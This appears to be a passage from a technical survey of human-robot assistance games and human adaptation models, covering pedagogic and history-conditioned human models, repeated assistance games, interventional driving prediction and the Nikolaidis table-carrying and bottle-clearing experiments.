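Only a side block is right for someone who wants the low shape, so k = 1, while either block is right for someone who wants the tall shape, so m = 2. With b′ = 1 − b, the probability R1 assigns to the low shape after a side block is at most 2b/(1 + b). If b is below one third, this is less than one half, so R1 still assigns a higher probability to the tall shape.

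Suppose b is 0.2 and the person wants the low shape. If they place a block at the side, R1's belief in the low shape rises to only one third, so it adds a block on top and completes the tall shape. If they place a block on top, R1 becomes certain that they want the tall shape and adds a block at the side. Both moves end in the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot short-term incorrigible, meaning that nothing the person can do in this round will correct it.

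This conclusion depends on allowing the person only two moves. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave out other moves, such as placing a block far away, because a person with either goal would be very unlikely to make them. They note that a robot seeing such a move would typically lose confidence and do nothing. A real user might discover this and use such a move to stop the robot in an emergency.

### How teaching removes the ceiling

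H2 avoids the problem because the two blocks lead to different behaviour from R1. R1 chooses its replies by the Boltzmann formula, so it sometimes picks the worse one. After a block on top, R1 is certain of the goal and errs less often than after a side block, when it is still unsure. If b is 0.2 and R1's rationality parameter is 1, the person can expect these rewards:

| The person's block | If they want the low shape | If they want the tall shape |
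|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A person who wants the tall shape now has a reason to place a block on top, while one who wants the low shape still places it at the side. R3 accounts for this, so it can identify the shape from the first block. If H2 always picks the best action, a block at the side raises R3's belief in the low shape to 1, however unlikely that shape was at the start.

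The argument depends on R1 being imperfect. If b is below one third and R1 never errs, it always completes the tall shape. Someone who wants the tall shape then earns 2 with either block, and someone who wants the low shape earns 0 with either, so neither person has a reason to prefer one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that as R1 approaches perfection, H2's sensitivity to small differences in value has to grow exponentially. In the example, someone who wants the tall shape needs a β of about 10 to place the block on top 99% of the time when R1's parameter is 1, and a β of about 1,800 when it is 10. People are unlikely to notice such small differences, though they might arrive at the same convention in a simpler way.

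Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning solves the whole game optimally if the game is action-separable. A game is action-separable if H2's best actions for different goals never overlap and the person loses nothing by using them, so the pair earns as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The person then reveals the goal with one action, and the rest is ordinary planning with a known goal. Checking for this property and finding the solution take about as much computation as planning with a known goal.

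The block game qualifies, but many other games do not. A game needs at least as many distinct human actions as goals, so the paperclip example does not qualify because it has three actions for infinitely many values of θ. When one action is best for several goals, the robot can only narrow down the possible goals, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave that case for future work. They calculated all their results without testing any people.

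### How would the person know the policy?

The main objection to all of these models is that the person has to be told the robot's policy or work it out. The optimal joint policy is the best the person and robot can do if they coordinate perfectly before the person learns the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming both players to follow such a plan is "clearly infeasible in reality", though they suggest it might help train people to teach better. They leave open how two independent players would arrive at policies that fit each other.

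A person who knows that the robot is pragmatic may still fail to coordinate with it, because there may be more than one equilibrium. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Pressing red for red and blue for blue is an equilibrium, but so is the reverse, and both give the same reward. If the person follows one convention and the robot the other, the robot brings the wrong object every time, even though each one's policy would work perfectly with a partner who shared its convention.

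In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a person who directs a robot's choices among several options without knowing at first which one gives the highest reward. The pair can learn as fast as possible if the person uses their actions purely as a code, but the robot can do arbitrarily badly if it decodes those actions differently than the person intended.

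Fisac and colleagues suggest that people tend to settle on conventions that stand out, such as matching the colours. Game theorists call these focal points. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac similarly use the lone builder H0 as a shared starting point for both players' reasoning. Their game is also easier than the button example, because the task rules out the reverse convention. Someone who wants the low shape has to place a block at the side, since a block on top would be wrong.

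Focal points help less when actions have no obvious meaning. A new user can easily see that tomatoes mean soup, but might not guess that doing nothing means a sandwich.

### Learning to coordinate through repetition

A pair that interacts many times could learn a convention. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (ICML 2026) show that this is possible in their repeated assistance game, where the goal can change from round to round. In each of T rounds, both players receive a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant never sees the goal, but it does see the reward, which is a substantial assumption when the reward represents a person's satisfaction.

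They measure success by assistance regret, the difference between what the pair earned and what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the same rounds. In its approximate form, it compares the pair with a fraction c of that best total:

regret = c · max Σₜ r(πᴴ, πᴬ; θₜ) − Σₜ r(πₜᴴ, πₜᴬ; θₜ)

The maximum is over all pairs of policies, where the human's policy πᴴ gives an action for each goal and the assistant's policy πᴬ gives a response to each human action. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round goes to zero, and the pair ends up earning at least the fraction c of the best possible reward.

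Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players with c = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction with this kind of regret unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems, are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false. The limit applies even if one planner chooses both policies, because finding a good joint plan is itself hard, so the limit would remain if the two players could talk freely.

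The 63% comes from diminishing returns. Once the assistant has fixed its reply to every human action, the person can pick the action with the best result for the current goal. The action-and-reply pairs form a menu, and a new pair adds less when the menu is already long. When returns diminish in this way, efficient algorithms can guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value.

The person works out a good joint plan from the goals so far and plays the human half of it. For each human action, the assistant runs a separate learning process to find by trial and error which response earns the most reward. With the coloured buttons, the person could keep pressing red for red, and the assistant would learn from the rewards what red means. The person should rarely change plans, and the assistant should adjust quickly when the person does.

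This answers much of the objection, but it drops the assumption that the person responds to the assistant's policy. The person's algorithm uses only the past goals and ignores the assistant's past actions. Because the person leads and the assistant follows, the person does not need to know the assistant's policy, and the two do not need to choose an equilibrium in advance.

Learning may take a very long time. Regret grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so halving the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. The bound also grows with the number of actions. With five actions each, and ignoring logarithms and hidden constants, it guarantees nothing until the pair has played more than two million rounds. This is the worst case, and real pairs could learn much faster.

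If the person and the assistant agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies, the person can use the code to announce each new plan instead of waiting for the assistant to discover it. The rate then improves to about T^(1/2), so halving the shortfall takes only four times as many rounds. Nobody knows whether a pair can reach this rate without agreeing on a code first.

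The person's half of the solution is also an algorithm that no ordinary user would run, since it tracks every past goal and repeatedly solves an optimisation problem. Each round is a single exchange, so the result does not yet cover long tasks with one fixed goal, such as building a house. The sequence of goals must also be fixed before the first round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that what the pair can learn is fundamentally limited if later goals may depend on earlier rounds.

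## People who adapt to what they have seen the robot do

Most people who work alongside a robot have watched it work but have never seen its program. Someone who has seen it go to the left-hand shelf three times will probably expect it to go there again and plan around that. The history-conditioned human models a person who responds to the robot's past actions, which a state-only human ignores, but who doesn't know what the robot would do in situations that have never come up.

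### The assumption and a test for it

The model is a fixed function πᴴ(aᴴ | h, θ), where h records the states so far and the players' actions in them. The person's behaviour may change a great deal as the history grows, but the function stays the same even when the designer installs a different robot policy.

This gives a test that separates the assumption from policy response. Take any two robot policies π and π′, and any history h that both could have produced. For every human action and every goal,

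P(aᴴ | h, θ; π) = P(aᴴ | h, θ; π′)

If people adapt only to what they have seen the robot do, two robots that have acted identically so far must face the same distribution of human actions, even if the robots would act differently next. A policy-responding human can violate this condition before anything has happened. For example, if one robot always fetches red parts and another always fetches blue ones, a person who knows which robot they have may choose a different first action depending on the robot.

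An experimenter could run the test without knowing anyone's goal, by randomly assigning people to two robots whose programs differ only from the fifth round onwards and comparing the first four rounds. Each robot chooses its actions from the history alone, so the probability of those actions is the same for every goal and cancels out of Bayes' rule. The same history is therefore equally good evidence about a person's goal under either robot's policy.

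If nobody tells the participants anything about the robots, the two groups must behave alike, apart from chance, because people cannot react to a program they know nothing about. This is the best argument for the assumption. If h records every way a person could learn about a robot's policy, the assumption holds automatically. It can fail if the designer leaves one of these ways out of h, or writes down a function that real people do not follow.

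The function can describe quite sophisticated people. Nikolaidis and colleagues include a model in which the person plays the best response to the robot's last action, according to the person's own reward. The function can describe this person because the last action is part of the history. It can also describe someone who starts with guesses about the robot's policy, updates them by Bayes' rule and plays the best response to what they now expect, provided that they start with the same guesses whichever robot they meet.

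The robot may not see all of the history that shapes a person's behaviour. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who repeatedly chooses among several options without knowing at first how rewarding each one is. The person learns from the rewards, but the robot sees only the choices. The person's behaviour can still be a fixed function of what they have experienced, but the robot has to treat their past rewards as hidden, along with anything else it doesn't know about them.

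### One planner and no equilibrium

With a pedagogic human, each player's policy depended on the other's, so the two had to be solved together. Fixing the human's policy πᴴ removes this mutual dependence and reduces the problem to an assistance POMDP, a reduction that Laidlaw and colleagues credit to Shah and colleagues (2020). The robot then only has to find the policy πᴿ that maximises J(πᴴ, πᴿ), where πᴴ is the same function for every πᴿ it considers.

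One step of the planning calculation shows why no equilibrium is left to solve. For a given history h and belief b, the human model gives the probability of each human action under each goal. The usual transition rule T gives the next state. The new actions and state then join the history, and Bayes' rule updates the belief. The value of being in that position is

V(h, b) = max over aᴿ of Σ b(θ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | h, θ) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · [R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ · V(h′, b′)]

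where the sum runs over goals, human actions and next states. Nothing on the right depends on how the person expects the robot to behave later, except through what h already contains. In a task of limited length, the planner can start at the last step and work backwards. Several plans may tie for the best value, but the robot can pick any of them, because the modelled person does not need to guess which one it picked. The problem of the red and blue buttons disappears too, since the human model already includes one convention or the other. Whether real users follow that convention is a separate matter.

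Modelling this adaptation makes the planning problem much larger. If each player has three actions, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences of joint actions in ten rounds. Nikolaidis and colleagues keep the problem manageable by assuming that people remember only the recent past.

Training the assistant is still hard after the equilibrium is removed, even when the modelled person has no memory. Laidlaw and colleagues first trained their Minecraft assistant against a fixed human model using PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. The basic version built on average none of the house, and their best improved version built 7%, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero. They think PPO fails because an assistant that doesn't yet know the blueprint mostly loses reward when it places or breaks blocks, so early in training it learns to do almost nothing.

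### Two doors and three rounds

A small game shows how much the choice of human model matters. In each of three rounds, the person picks door A or door B, then the robot sees the choice and picks a door. They earn 1 if both pick A, 3 if both pick B, and nothing if they pick different doors. The person starts at A out of habit. After a match, the person keeps the same door, and after a mismatch, the person switches to the robot's door with probability α, their adaptability.

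A robot that always matches the person earns 1 in every round, or 3 in total. Alternatively, it can pick B once, to show the person the other door, and match them from then on. The first round then earns nothing. With probability α the person moves to B and the last two rounds earn 6, and otherwise they stay at A and the last two rounds earn 2. The expected total is

6α + 2(1 − α) = 2 + 4α

which exceeds 3 only if α is above one quarter.

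| The robot's plan | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | The person knows the plan and the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always match the person | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Pick B once, then match | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Always pick B | 0 | 3.75 | 6 | 9 |

The last column describes a policy-responding human, who goes to B in the first round whichever plan the robot has. A designer who assumes such a person has no reason to prefer one row to another, and could choose "always pick B", which earns nothing with someone who never adapts. Even with someone who always adapts, that plan earns only 6, because they have to see the robot at B before they follow it. Telling them the plan in advance would add 3.

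A state-only model would predict that the person chooses A every time, so the robot would plan to match. It would then never create the mismatch that could prove the model wrong.

If the person stays at A after the robot has picked B once, trying again is worthwhile only when α is above one half, because only one round is left to benefit. This assumes that the robot knows α and that the person's decisions are independent from round to round. Suppose instead that half of all people always move and the other half never do. Picking B once still earns 4 on average, but a single refusal now shows that the person will never move, so the robot should match them from then on. The planner can handle this by treating α as hidden, like the goal.

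### Announcements, reputation and memory between sessions

Someone who reads a sign saying that the robot always uses door B may go to B in the first round, while someone who sees no sign starts at A. If h contains only the moves in the game, the two people have the same history but act differently, so the test fails. A manual, a demonstration video or a colleague's warning could have the same effect.

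A designer can add the manual to the history of what the person has seen, as long as its text is the same whichever policy the robot runs. But if the manual accurately describes the policy, changing what the robot would do in the third round changes the text, and may change what the person does in the first. The designer still has only one policy to choose, but can no longer calculate its value one step at a time, because the person's first action now depends on the whole policy.

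A robot's reputation also changes how people behave towards it, but more slowly. How the robot treats its first thousand users may shape what the next thousand expect of it. A designer's model of users could be accurate for each user during one session and still become outdated, because the policy built on it has changed what new users believe when they arrive.

The person's own memory also decides how long the game really is. Over T rounds, always matching earns T, and picking B once before matching earns (T − 1)(1 + 2α), so it pays to show B if

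α > 1 / (2(T − 1))

If someone goes back to A at the start of each of ten three-round sessions, the threshold stays at one quarter. If they carry on where they left off, the ten sessions amount to one 30-round game and the threshold falls to 1/58, or less than 2%. A mismatch that looks wasteful within one session can therefore be very worthwhile over all ten. Harmful effects, such as lost trust, also last longer. A planner that considers only the current session gives no weight to any trust the robot loses in the final round.

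People seem to carry what they learn about an opponent from one encounter to the next, at least in competitive games. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* cites work by Batzilis and colleagues, who found that players facing a new opponent stayed closer to the equilibrium mix of moves, then used what they had learned to exploit that opponent in later encounters.

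### A driver cannot react to a manoeuvre not yet made

Researchers on self-driving cars have their own version of the test. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) use the term conditional behaviour prediction for the task of answering "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Their model receives a candidate path for the self-driving car and predicts the path of another car. Researchers can train it on recorded traffic by treating one of the recorded cars as the self-driving car.

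Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, argue that a planner should not rely on these answers. Their example is a robot car that plans to force its way into a roundabout where another driver has the right of way. Suppose that in 100 recordings (the numbers are invented) the driver in the roundabout slowed down 70 times and drove on 30 times, and the waiting driver entered only when the other slowed down. A model trained on these recordings would predict that the other driver is certain to slow down if the robot car enters, because that happened in every recording where a car entered. But the recorded drivers entered because the other driver had slowed down, and a robot car that enters regardless will also meet drivers like the 30 who did not slow down.

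Write x for the human driver's path and y for the robot car's. The two predictions are

conditional: p(x | y) ∝ Πₜ p(xₜ | earlier x and y) · p(yₜ | earlier x and y)

interventional: p(x | do(y)) = Πₜ p(xₜ | earlier x and y)

The symbol "do", from the theory of causation, means that somebody sets y instead of observing it. The extra factor in the conditional prediction is the probability that the recorded driver would have followed path y, given how the other car was behaving. This factor gives more weight to versions of x that would have made path y attractive. In effect, the model describes a human driver who knows the robot car's plan in advance.

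The interventional prediction applies the history-conditioned assumption to traffic. If two plans for the robot car are the same for the first two seconds, the predictions for the other car must also be the same for those two seconds. Drivers can still anticipate the robot car's next move from what it has already done. For example, a driver who sees it speed up may guess that it will try to go first.

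Tang and colleagues simulated two cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths would cross. The human car travelled at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5, so the human would normally go first. The robot car then accelerated hard. In the conditional prediction, the human always yielded and the cars never collided. When they simulated the manoeuvre itself, the human sometimes did not yield, and otherwise braked much later than predicted.

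Tang and colleagues also examined Trajectron++, an existing prediction model, on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. They divided six seconds of the robot car's future path into three equal parts and measured how much each part improved the prediction of the other car's first two seconds. The two later parts, which came after those two seconds, should have made no difference, but each helped about a third as much as the first. One component of the model summarised the robot car's whole future path before the model made any prediction. When they disconnected it, the average effect of the later parts fell to almost zero.

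Fixing the leak, so that early predictions no longer depended on later parts of the robot car's plan, made the model look worse on one standard measure. Compared with a version that knew nothing about the robot car's future, the original model improved the likelihood score by 13.4%, and the corrected one by only 4.8%. The errors in predicted position hardly differed between the two. The faulty model scores better on recordings because the recorded driver's later moves are evidence of what the other car did earlier. *Interventional Behavior Prediction* therefore proposes that a benchmark should compare only models without this leak. This is a minimum requirement, since a model can meet it and still be wrong about manoeuvres that rarely appear in the data. Tang and colleagues did not measure how many accidents the leak might cause, which would take tests in live traffic or a realistic simulation.

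*MotionLM* (2023) reports the same pattern for another prediction model. Its accuracy improved more when it received a car's whole future path at once than when it received the path step by step. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car stopped behind another vehicle. If the model is given the car's whole plan, driving into the space the vehicle in front now occupies can look safe, because in recorded traffic the car behind usually moves off when the one in front does.

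As one remedy, Tang and colleagues suggest training a model that predicts all the cars together, then forcing the robot car to follow its plan. A model that works one step at a time is well suited to this, because the other cars can respond only to steps that have already happened. *INTERACT* (2026), a driving planner, conditions an existing step-by-step predictor, SMART, on the robot car's plan without retraining it.

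### When adaptation approaches best response

A person who knows nothing about the robot's policy may eventually act as if they knew it. Suppose the robot at the two doors always picks B. The probability that the person is still at A after n mismatches is (1 − α)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero for any α above zero. However long the game lasts, the pair earns on average at most 3/α less than if the person had gone to B from the start. If α is 0.2, that is 15 units, or half a per cent of the 3,000 available over 1,000 rounds. In a three-round game, the pair earns on average 1.68 out of a possible 9.

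Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, state the general condition. They study institutions that judge people by a rule, such as a bank's lending criteria, and people who adjust their behaviour to get a better result. If the institution keeps rule ρ in place while people make τ adjustments μ₁, μ₂ and so on, they assume that

(1/τ) Σⱼ E[C(μⱼ, ρ)] − min C(μ, ρ) → 0 as τ → ∞

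where C is the cost to the people and the minimum is over everything they could do. On average, people end up doing as well as if they had played the best response to ρ throughout. The condition does not require them to know ρ in advance or to follow any particular learning method.

Remembering what the robot has done is not enough for a person to approach the best response. If the robot always matches the person's choice, the best response is to pick B, which earns 3 a round. The person in the example starts at A and never experiences a mismatch, so they keep choosing A and earn 1 a round forever. To approach the best response, they would have to try B themselves or see some other sign that it earns more.

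It also matters whether people keep what they have learned when the policy changes. Zrnic and colleagues consider people who adjust by gradient descent (repeated small steps in the direction that lowers their loss). They show that, under some conditions on the shape of the losses, the institution can learn a good rule even if it changes the rule after a fixed number of these steps, provided people start each period where they finished the last one. If people start afresh in every period, the extra loss grows in proportion to the number of periods. The door example shows a similar effect. With α at 0.2, a robot that always picks B earns about 75 over 30 rounds from a person who remembers, and about 17 over ten sessions of three rounds from a person who starts again at A each session. Always matching would earn 30 in both cases.

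Real people can need many rounds to learn how an opponent plays. The same rock–scissors–paper paper cites work by Brockbank and colleagues, who paired people with computer opponents that followed simple sequential rules. Players typically gained no visible advantage until they had played tens of rounds, and some rules were much harder to exploit than others. If someone uses a robot only a few times, it is therefore safer to model how they learn than to assume they have finished learning.

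### How the speed of updating decides who leads

So far the robot's policy has stayed fixed while the person learned. Many systems also update in response to their users, and then it matters whether the system or the user changes faster. Game theorists model this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to an action and a follower plays the best response to it.

Zrnic and colleagues show that the slower player can become the leader. If a company retrains its spam filter every few months, spammers have time to find emails that get past it, so the company should choose a filter that will still work after they have adapted. If the company retrains every two hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers become the leaders. Their success now depends on the next filter, so they do best to choose emails that lead to a filter that suits them. Zrnic and colleagues describe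 a similar case in which groups of ride-hailing drivers logged off together so that the pricing algorithm would detect a shortage and raise fares.

Both the institution and the people it scores can do better when the people lead and the institution follows. In one model, an institution predicts an outcome by linear regression, and people can shift their measured characteristics by up to two units to raise their predicted score. With the true effect scaled to 1, the institution's avoidable loss is 0.40 if it leads and 0.25 if the people lead, while the people's average gain in score rises from 0.40 to 0.50. When the people lead, they shift by only one unit, because a larger shift would make the retrained model give less weight to the characteristics they are manipulating.

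Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested how the speed at which a machine adapts affects what people do. Twenty participants moved a mouse or a finger to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on their own action and on a machine's action, which they could not see. The machine adjusted its action by gradient descent, at one of seven speeds, to minimise a different quantity. At the slowest speed, play settled near the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own action. At the fastest, it settled near the Stackelberg equilibrium with the human as leader, which was better for the human.

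Slowness did not make this machine the leader, because it never took the person's response into account. The slow institution in Zrnic and colleagues' theory takes people's responses into account by trying out rules and judging each one by the results after people have adapted. In another experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, the machine compared policies in a similar way, and play moved to the machine's optimum, which left the participants worse off.

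Nobody had told the participants the machine's policy, yet their behaviour was close to the best response to it in all three experiments. The task made this unusually easy because they saw their cost continuously and had only one quantity to adjust, so they could make a small movement and immediately see which way to go. People who share a building site or a kitchen with a robot get slower and less precise feedback.

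When a person and a robot share a reward and both know what it is, either could lead without reducing that reward, because each would choose the same best pair of actions. In an assistance game, only the person knows the goal, so they also have to inform the robot about it through their choices. In the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the guarantee for the pair holds with any learning algorithm that makes the assistant's average regret approach zero over time.

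## Models of human adaptation and tests with people

In the two-door game, the robot's best plan depended on α, the probability that a person switches to the robot's door after a mismatch. A robot meeting someone for the first time doesn't know α and has to estimate it from how the person reacts when the two disagree, but disagreeing takes time and may annoy the person. Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues formulated this as a planning problem in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* and tested the resulting robot with people.

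In their example, a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. They can turn it so that the robot faces either the door or back into the room. Facing the door is better because the robot's sensors can then detect the exit, but the person doesn't know this and may prefer the other way. If the two push in opposite directions, the table doesn't turn.

This reverses the assistance game, where only the person knows which outcome is best. Here the robot knows the best outcome from the start and has to find out how willing the person is to change. The experiments that follow therefore provide evidence about how people adapt to a robot, but little evidence about whether a robot can work out what people want.

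### The bounded-memory model

The Bounded-memory Adaptation Model (BAM) models the human as history-conditioned, with a short memory. It describes behaviour as modes, each a complete way of doing the task that specifies both players' actions. The table task has two modes, one for each direction of rotation. Larger tasks may not need many more. In pilot studies, Nikolaidis and colleagues found that people kept to a few dominant strategies even when very many action sequences would have completed the task.

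The modelled person looks back over the last k steps. Their own mode, m_H, is the one they followed most often in those steps, and the robot's mode, m_R, is the one it seemed to follow most often. The person's next action then comes from

m_R with probability α, or m_H with probability 1 − α

apart from a small chance of some other action. Someone with α = 0 never gives way, and someone with α = 1 always does.

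The short memory keeps planning feasible. With two modes and a memory of k steps, there are 2²ᵏ possible recent histories, which is 64 for three steps and more than a million for ten. But a memory that is too short can mislead the robot. In a pilot with 30 people and k = 1, the two partners sometimes kept changing sides at the same moment. When the person then returned to the direction they preferred, it matched the robot's direction one step earlier, so the robot wrongly concluded that they had adapted to it. This happened in 23% of the samples, and some participants were very dissatisfied. With k = 3, the robot could tell which direction the person had favoured overall.

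### Leading, then yielding

The robot can't see α, so it plans with a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a POMDP that separates what the robot can see (the table's angle and the recent modes) from what it can't. In the table task, α could take five values, all equally likely at the start. If we ignore the small chance of random actions, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities.

| Value of α | At the start | Person switches after one disagreement | Person refuses once | Person refuses twice |
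|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Average α | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The probabilities don't change while the person is doing what the robot does, because the person then has nothing to switch to.

In the three-round door game, a robot with these starting probabilities should pick door B first. If the person refuses, the average α falls to 0.25, which is too low to justify a second attempt, so the robot should match the person from then on. In a longer game, another attempt is worthwhile even after two refusals, as long as at least five rounds remain.

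The robot gives way to a stubborn partner because the table won't turn otherwise. This calculation doesn't include trust or annoyance, but Nikolaidis and colleagues expected that giving way would also preserve people's trust, which they measured with questionnaires.

### The table-carrying experiment

Participants, recruited online, chose rotations by clicking buttons and watched videos of the result. Nikolaidis and colleagues excluded anyone who already preferred the robot's direction and analysed data from 69 people in three groups. One group worked with a robot that always turned the table the better way. Another worked with a robot that used BAM. The third did cross-training, where the person and the robot swap roles so that the robot can learn the person's preference.

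Everyone in the fixed group turned the table in the robot's direction, since they could not finish otherwise. With BAM, 57% of people switched to the better direction, compared with 26% after cross-training (p = 0.036). People rated the BAM robot as more trustworthy than the fixed one, a barely significant difference (p = 0.048), but their answers to two questions about satisfaction did not differ significantly. On trust and four other measures, the BAM robot's ratings were at most half a point below those for cross-training on a five-point scale.

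Several people who adapted thought the robot had a reason, such as a lack of room to turn the other way. Among those who did not want to adapt, some called the fixed robot stubborn, and others said the BAM robot had understood which way they wanted to go.

Unsurprisingly, more people change direction with a robot that tries to lead them than with one trained to follow their preference. The more interesting claim is that estimating α helps, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. A much simpler robot that insisted for two steps and then gave in might have done just as well, but the comparison didn't include one. Some people may also have switched only to get the task over with, because the table didn't move while they and the robot disagreed.

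### When only the robot can move

A person with a joystick can signal what they want, but the robot arm does all the moving, so a robot rewarded only for the task could ignore the person without losing any reward. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) therefore added a penalty for each step on which the robot appears to follow a different mode from the person's.

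The task was to clear two bottles from a table. Reaching the better bottle first earned a reward of 11, reaching the other first earned 10, and each step of open disagreement carried a penalty of 0.32. Ignoring discounting, the penalties add up to 0.96 after three steps and 1.28 after four, so the robot can insist for about three steps before they exceed the 1 point gained by reaching the better bottle first. The designer chooses these values, which determine how persistent the robot is.

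The person's current goal is now hidden as well as α, and unlike the goal in Javdani and colleagues' shared-autonomy system, it can change. The person also has to guess what the robot is doing. The probability that they move to mode m′ is

P(m′) = Σ P(m′ | α, m_H, m_R) · P(m_R | recent robot actions)

summed over the robot's possible modes. Suppose the person wants the left bottle and the arm moves straight ahead, so that either bottle looks equally likely. The chance that they switch to the right bottle is then α/2, and the expected penalty is also halved. Moving ahead is a cheap way to wait and see what the person does.

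This caution can backfire. In simulations, the robot sometimes took the better bottle even with users whose α was 0. These users had pushed the joystick forward at first, and by the time the robot had identified them as stubborn, it was so close to that bottle that it carried on.

In the experiment, 51 people used a real robot arm. Each chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then designated the other as better. Of the 16 people who worked with the adaptive robot, nine (56%) went to the better bottle in the last of three trials. Of the 17 whose robot only helped them reach their chosen bottle, 15 never switched bottles. The remaining participants had a robot that always went to the better bottle and so scored highest by design. They trusted their robot less than the adaptive group trusted theirs (p = 0.010), while trust in the adaptive robot and the purely helpful one did not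 differ significantly.

Part of the gap in trust may come from the instructions. Nikolaidis and colleagues report telling people in the adaptive and purely helpful groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They don't report giving this warning to the fixed group, whose robot ignored inputs most. The higher team scores also need careful interpretation, because they reflect values that the researchers assigned to the bottles, and participants had no way to find out that one bottle was better.

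### Asking instead of pushing

A robot that can talk has another way to show its preference besides pushing the table. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) gave the table-carrying robot two kinds of speech. The robot could give a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", or say something about itself, such as "I think I know the best way of doing the task".

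Their model gives each person a second hidden number, the probability c of complying with a spoken command, because people may respond differently to words and to pushes. A statement about the robot, by contrast, changes α and c. To estimate the change in α, the researchers divided the number of times each person switched by the number of disagreements, before and after the robot made its statement. People whose α had been at least 0.5 became very adaptable, but some of those with low values did not change.

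The main experiment had 151 participants, and a follow-up with 52 people tested a more assertive wording.

| What the robot could do | Share who switched to the better direction |
|---|---|
| Push only | 60% |
| Push, or say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| Push, or say "I know the best way of doing the task" (follow-up) | 90% |
| Push, or give a command | 100% |

Commands worked significantly better than pushing alone or the original statement. The difference between pushing alone and the original statement was not significant, and neither was the difference between the two wordings. Trust ratings for the commanding robot were statistically equivalent to those for the silent one. Nikolaidis and colleagues could not show this equivalence for the robot that said it thought it knew best. Many participants doubted this robot's claim, which they could not check and which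 it did not explain. The researchers suggest that a more informative explanation, such as that the robot's forward camera can't see the door, might work better.

The result means that α measured with a silent robot may not help designers predict how the same person would respond to a request. Even with robots that never speak, α may depend on how and why the robot and the person disagree.

### Learning one robot action at a time

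In BAM, a person either keeps to their own way of doing the task or adopts the robot's. But the best response to a robot is often to do something quite different from either. For example, someone who sees a robot knock over a bin may start moving the bin out of its way. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) call this partial adaptation in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*.

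In their task, a person and a robot clear a table over three rounds. The person can put cups in a blue bin, move a bin or empty a water bottle. The robot can pick up the closest bottle, pick up both bottles or do nothing. It has two faults that the person doesn't know about. When it reaches for the closest bottle, it pushes the blue bin off the table unless the person has moved a bin out of the way, and it can't lift the far bottle while there is water in it. The reward is the number of objects that end up in the bins.

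| Robot's action | Person clears the cups | Person also moves a bin | Person also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the closest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The person plays the best response to the robot's action according to their own version of this table, which is wrong at first. They see no reason to move the bin or empty the bottle, so they just clear the cups. After each round, they have a 0.9 probability of learning the true rewards for the action the robot took. They learn nothing about its other actions, and they remember what they learn.

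Nikolaidis and colleagues compared this with complete adaptation, in which a person who sees one failure learns the whole table with the same probability. The two assumptions lead to different plans, as the expected totals over three rounds show.

| Robot's plan | Person learns only about the action seen | Person learns the whole table at once |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing in every round | 6.00 | 6.00 |
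| Closest bottle in every round | 6.78 | 6.78 |
| Closest bottle once, then both bottles twice | 4.60 | 8.56 |
| Both bottles in every round | 7.56 | 7.56 |

A robot that assumes complete adaptation starts with the closest bottle, expecting the person to work out from the fallen bin that the far bottle is too heavy. A robot that assumes partial adaptation tries both bottles straight away. It earns nothing in the first round, but the person learns what they need for the other two rounds.

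The general partial-adaptation problem is hard because the robot may be unsure which actions the person has learned about. With m robot actions, there are 3ᵐ states to consider. If the robot can see after each round whether the person has learned, the time needed to find the best plan grows only in proportion to the number of actions times the number of rounds. Once the person has learned about any action, the robot should repeat the best action the person knows for the rest of the game, because trying a better one that the person doesn't yet understand would have been more worthwhile earlier, when more rounds were left to benefit from it.

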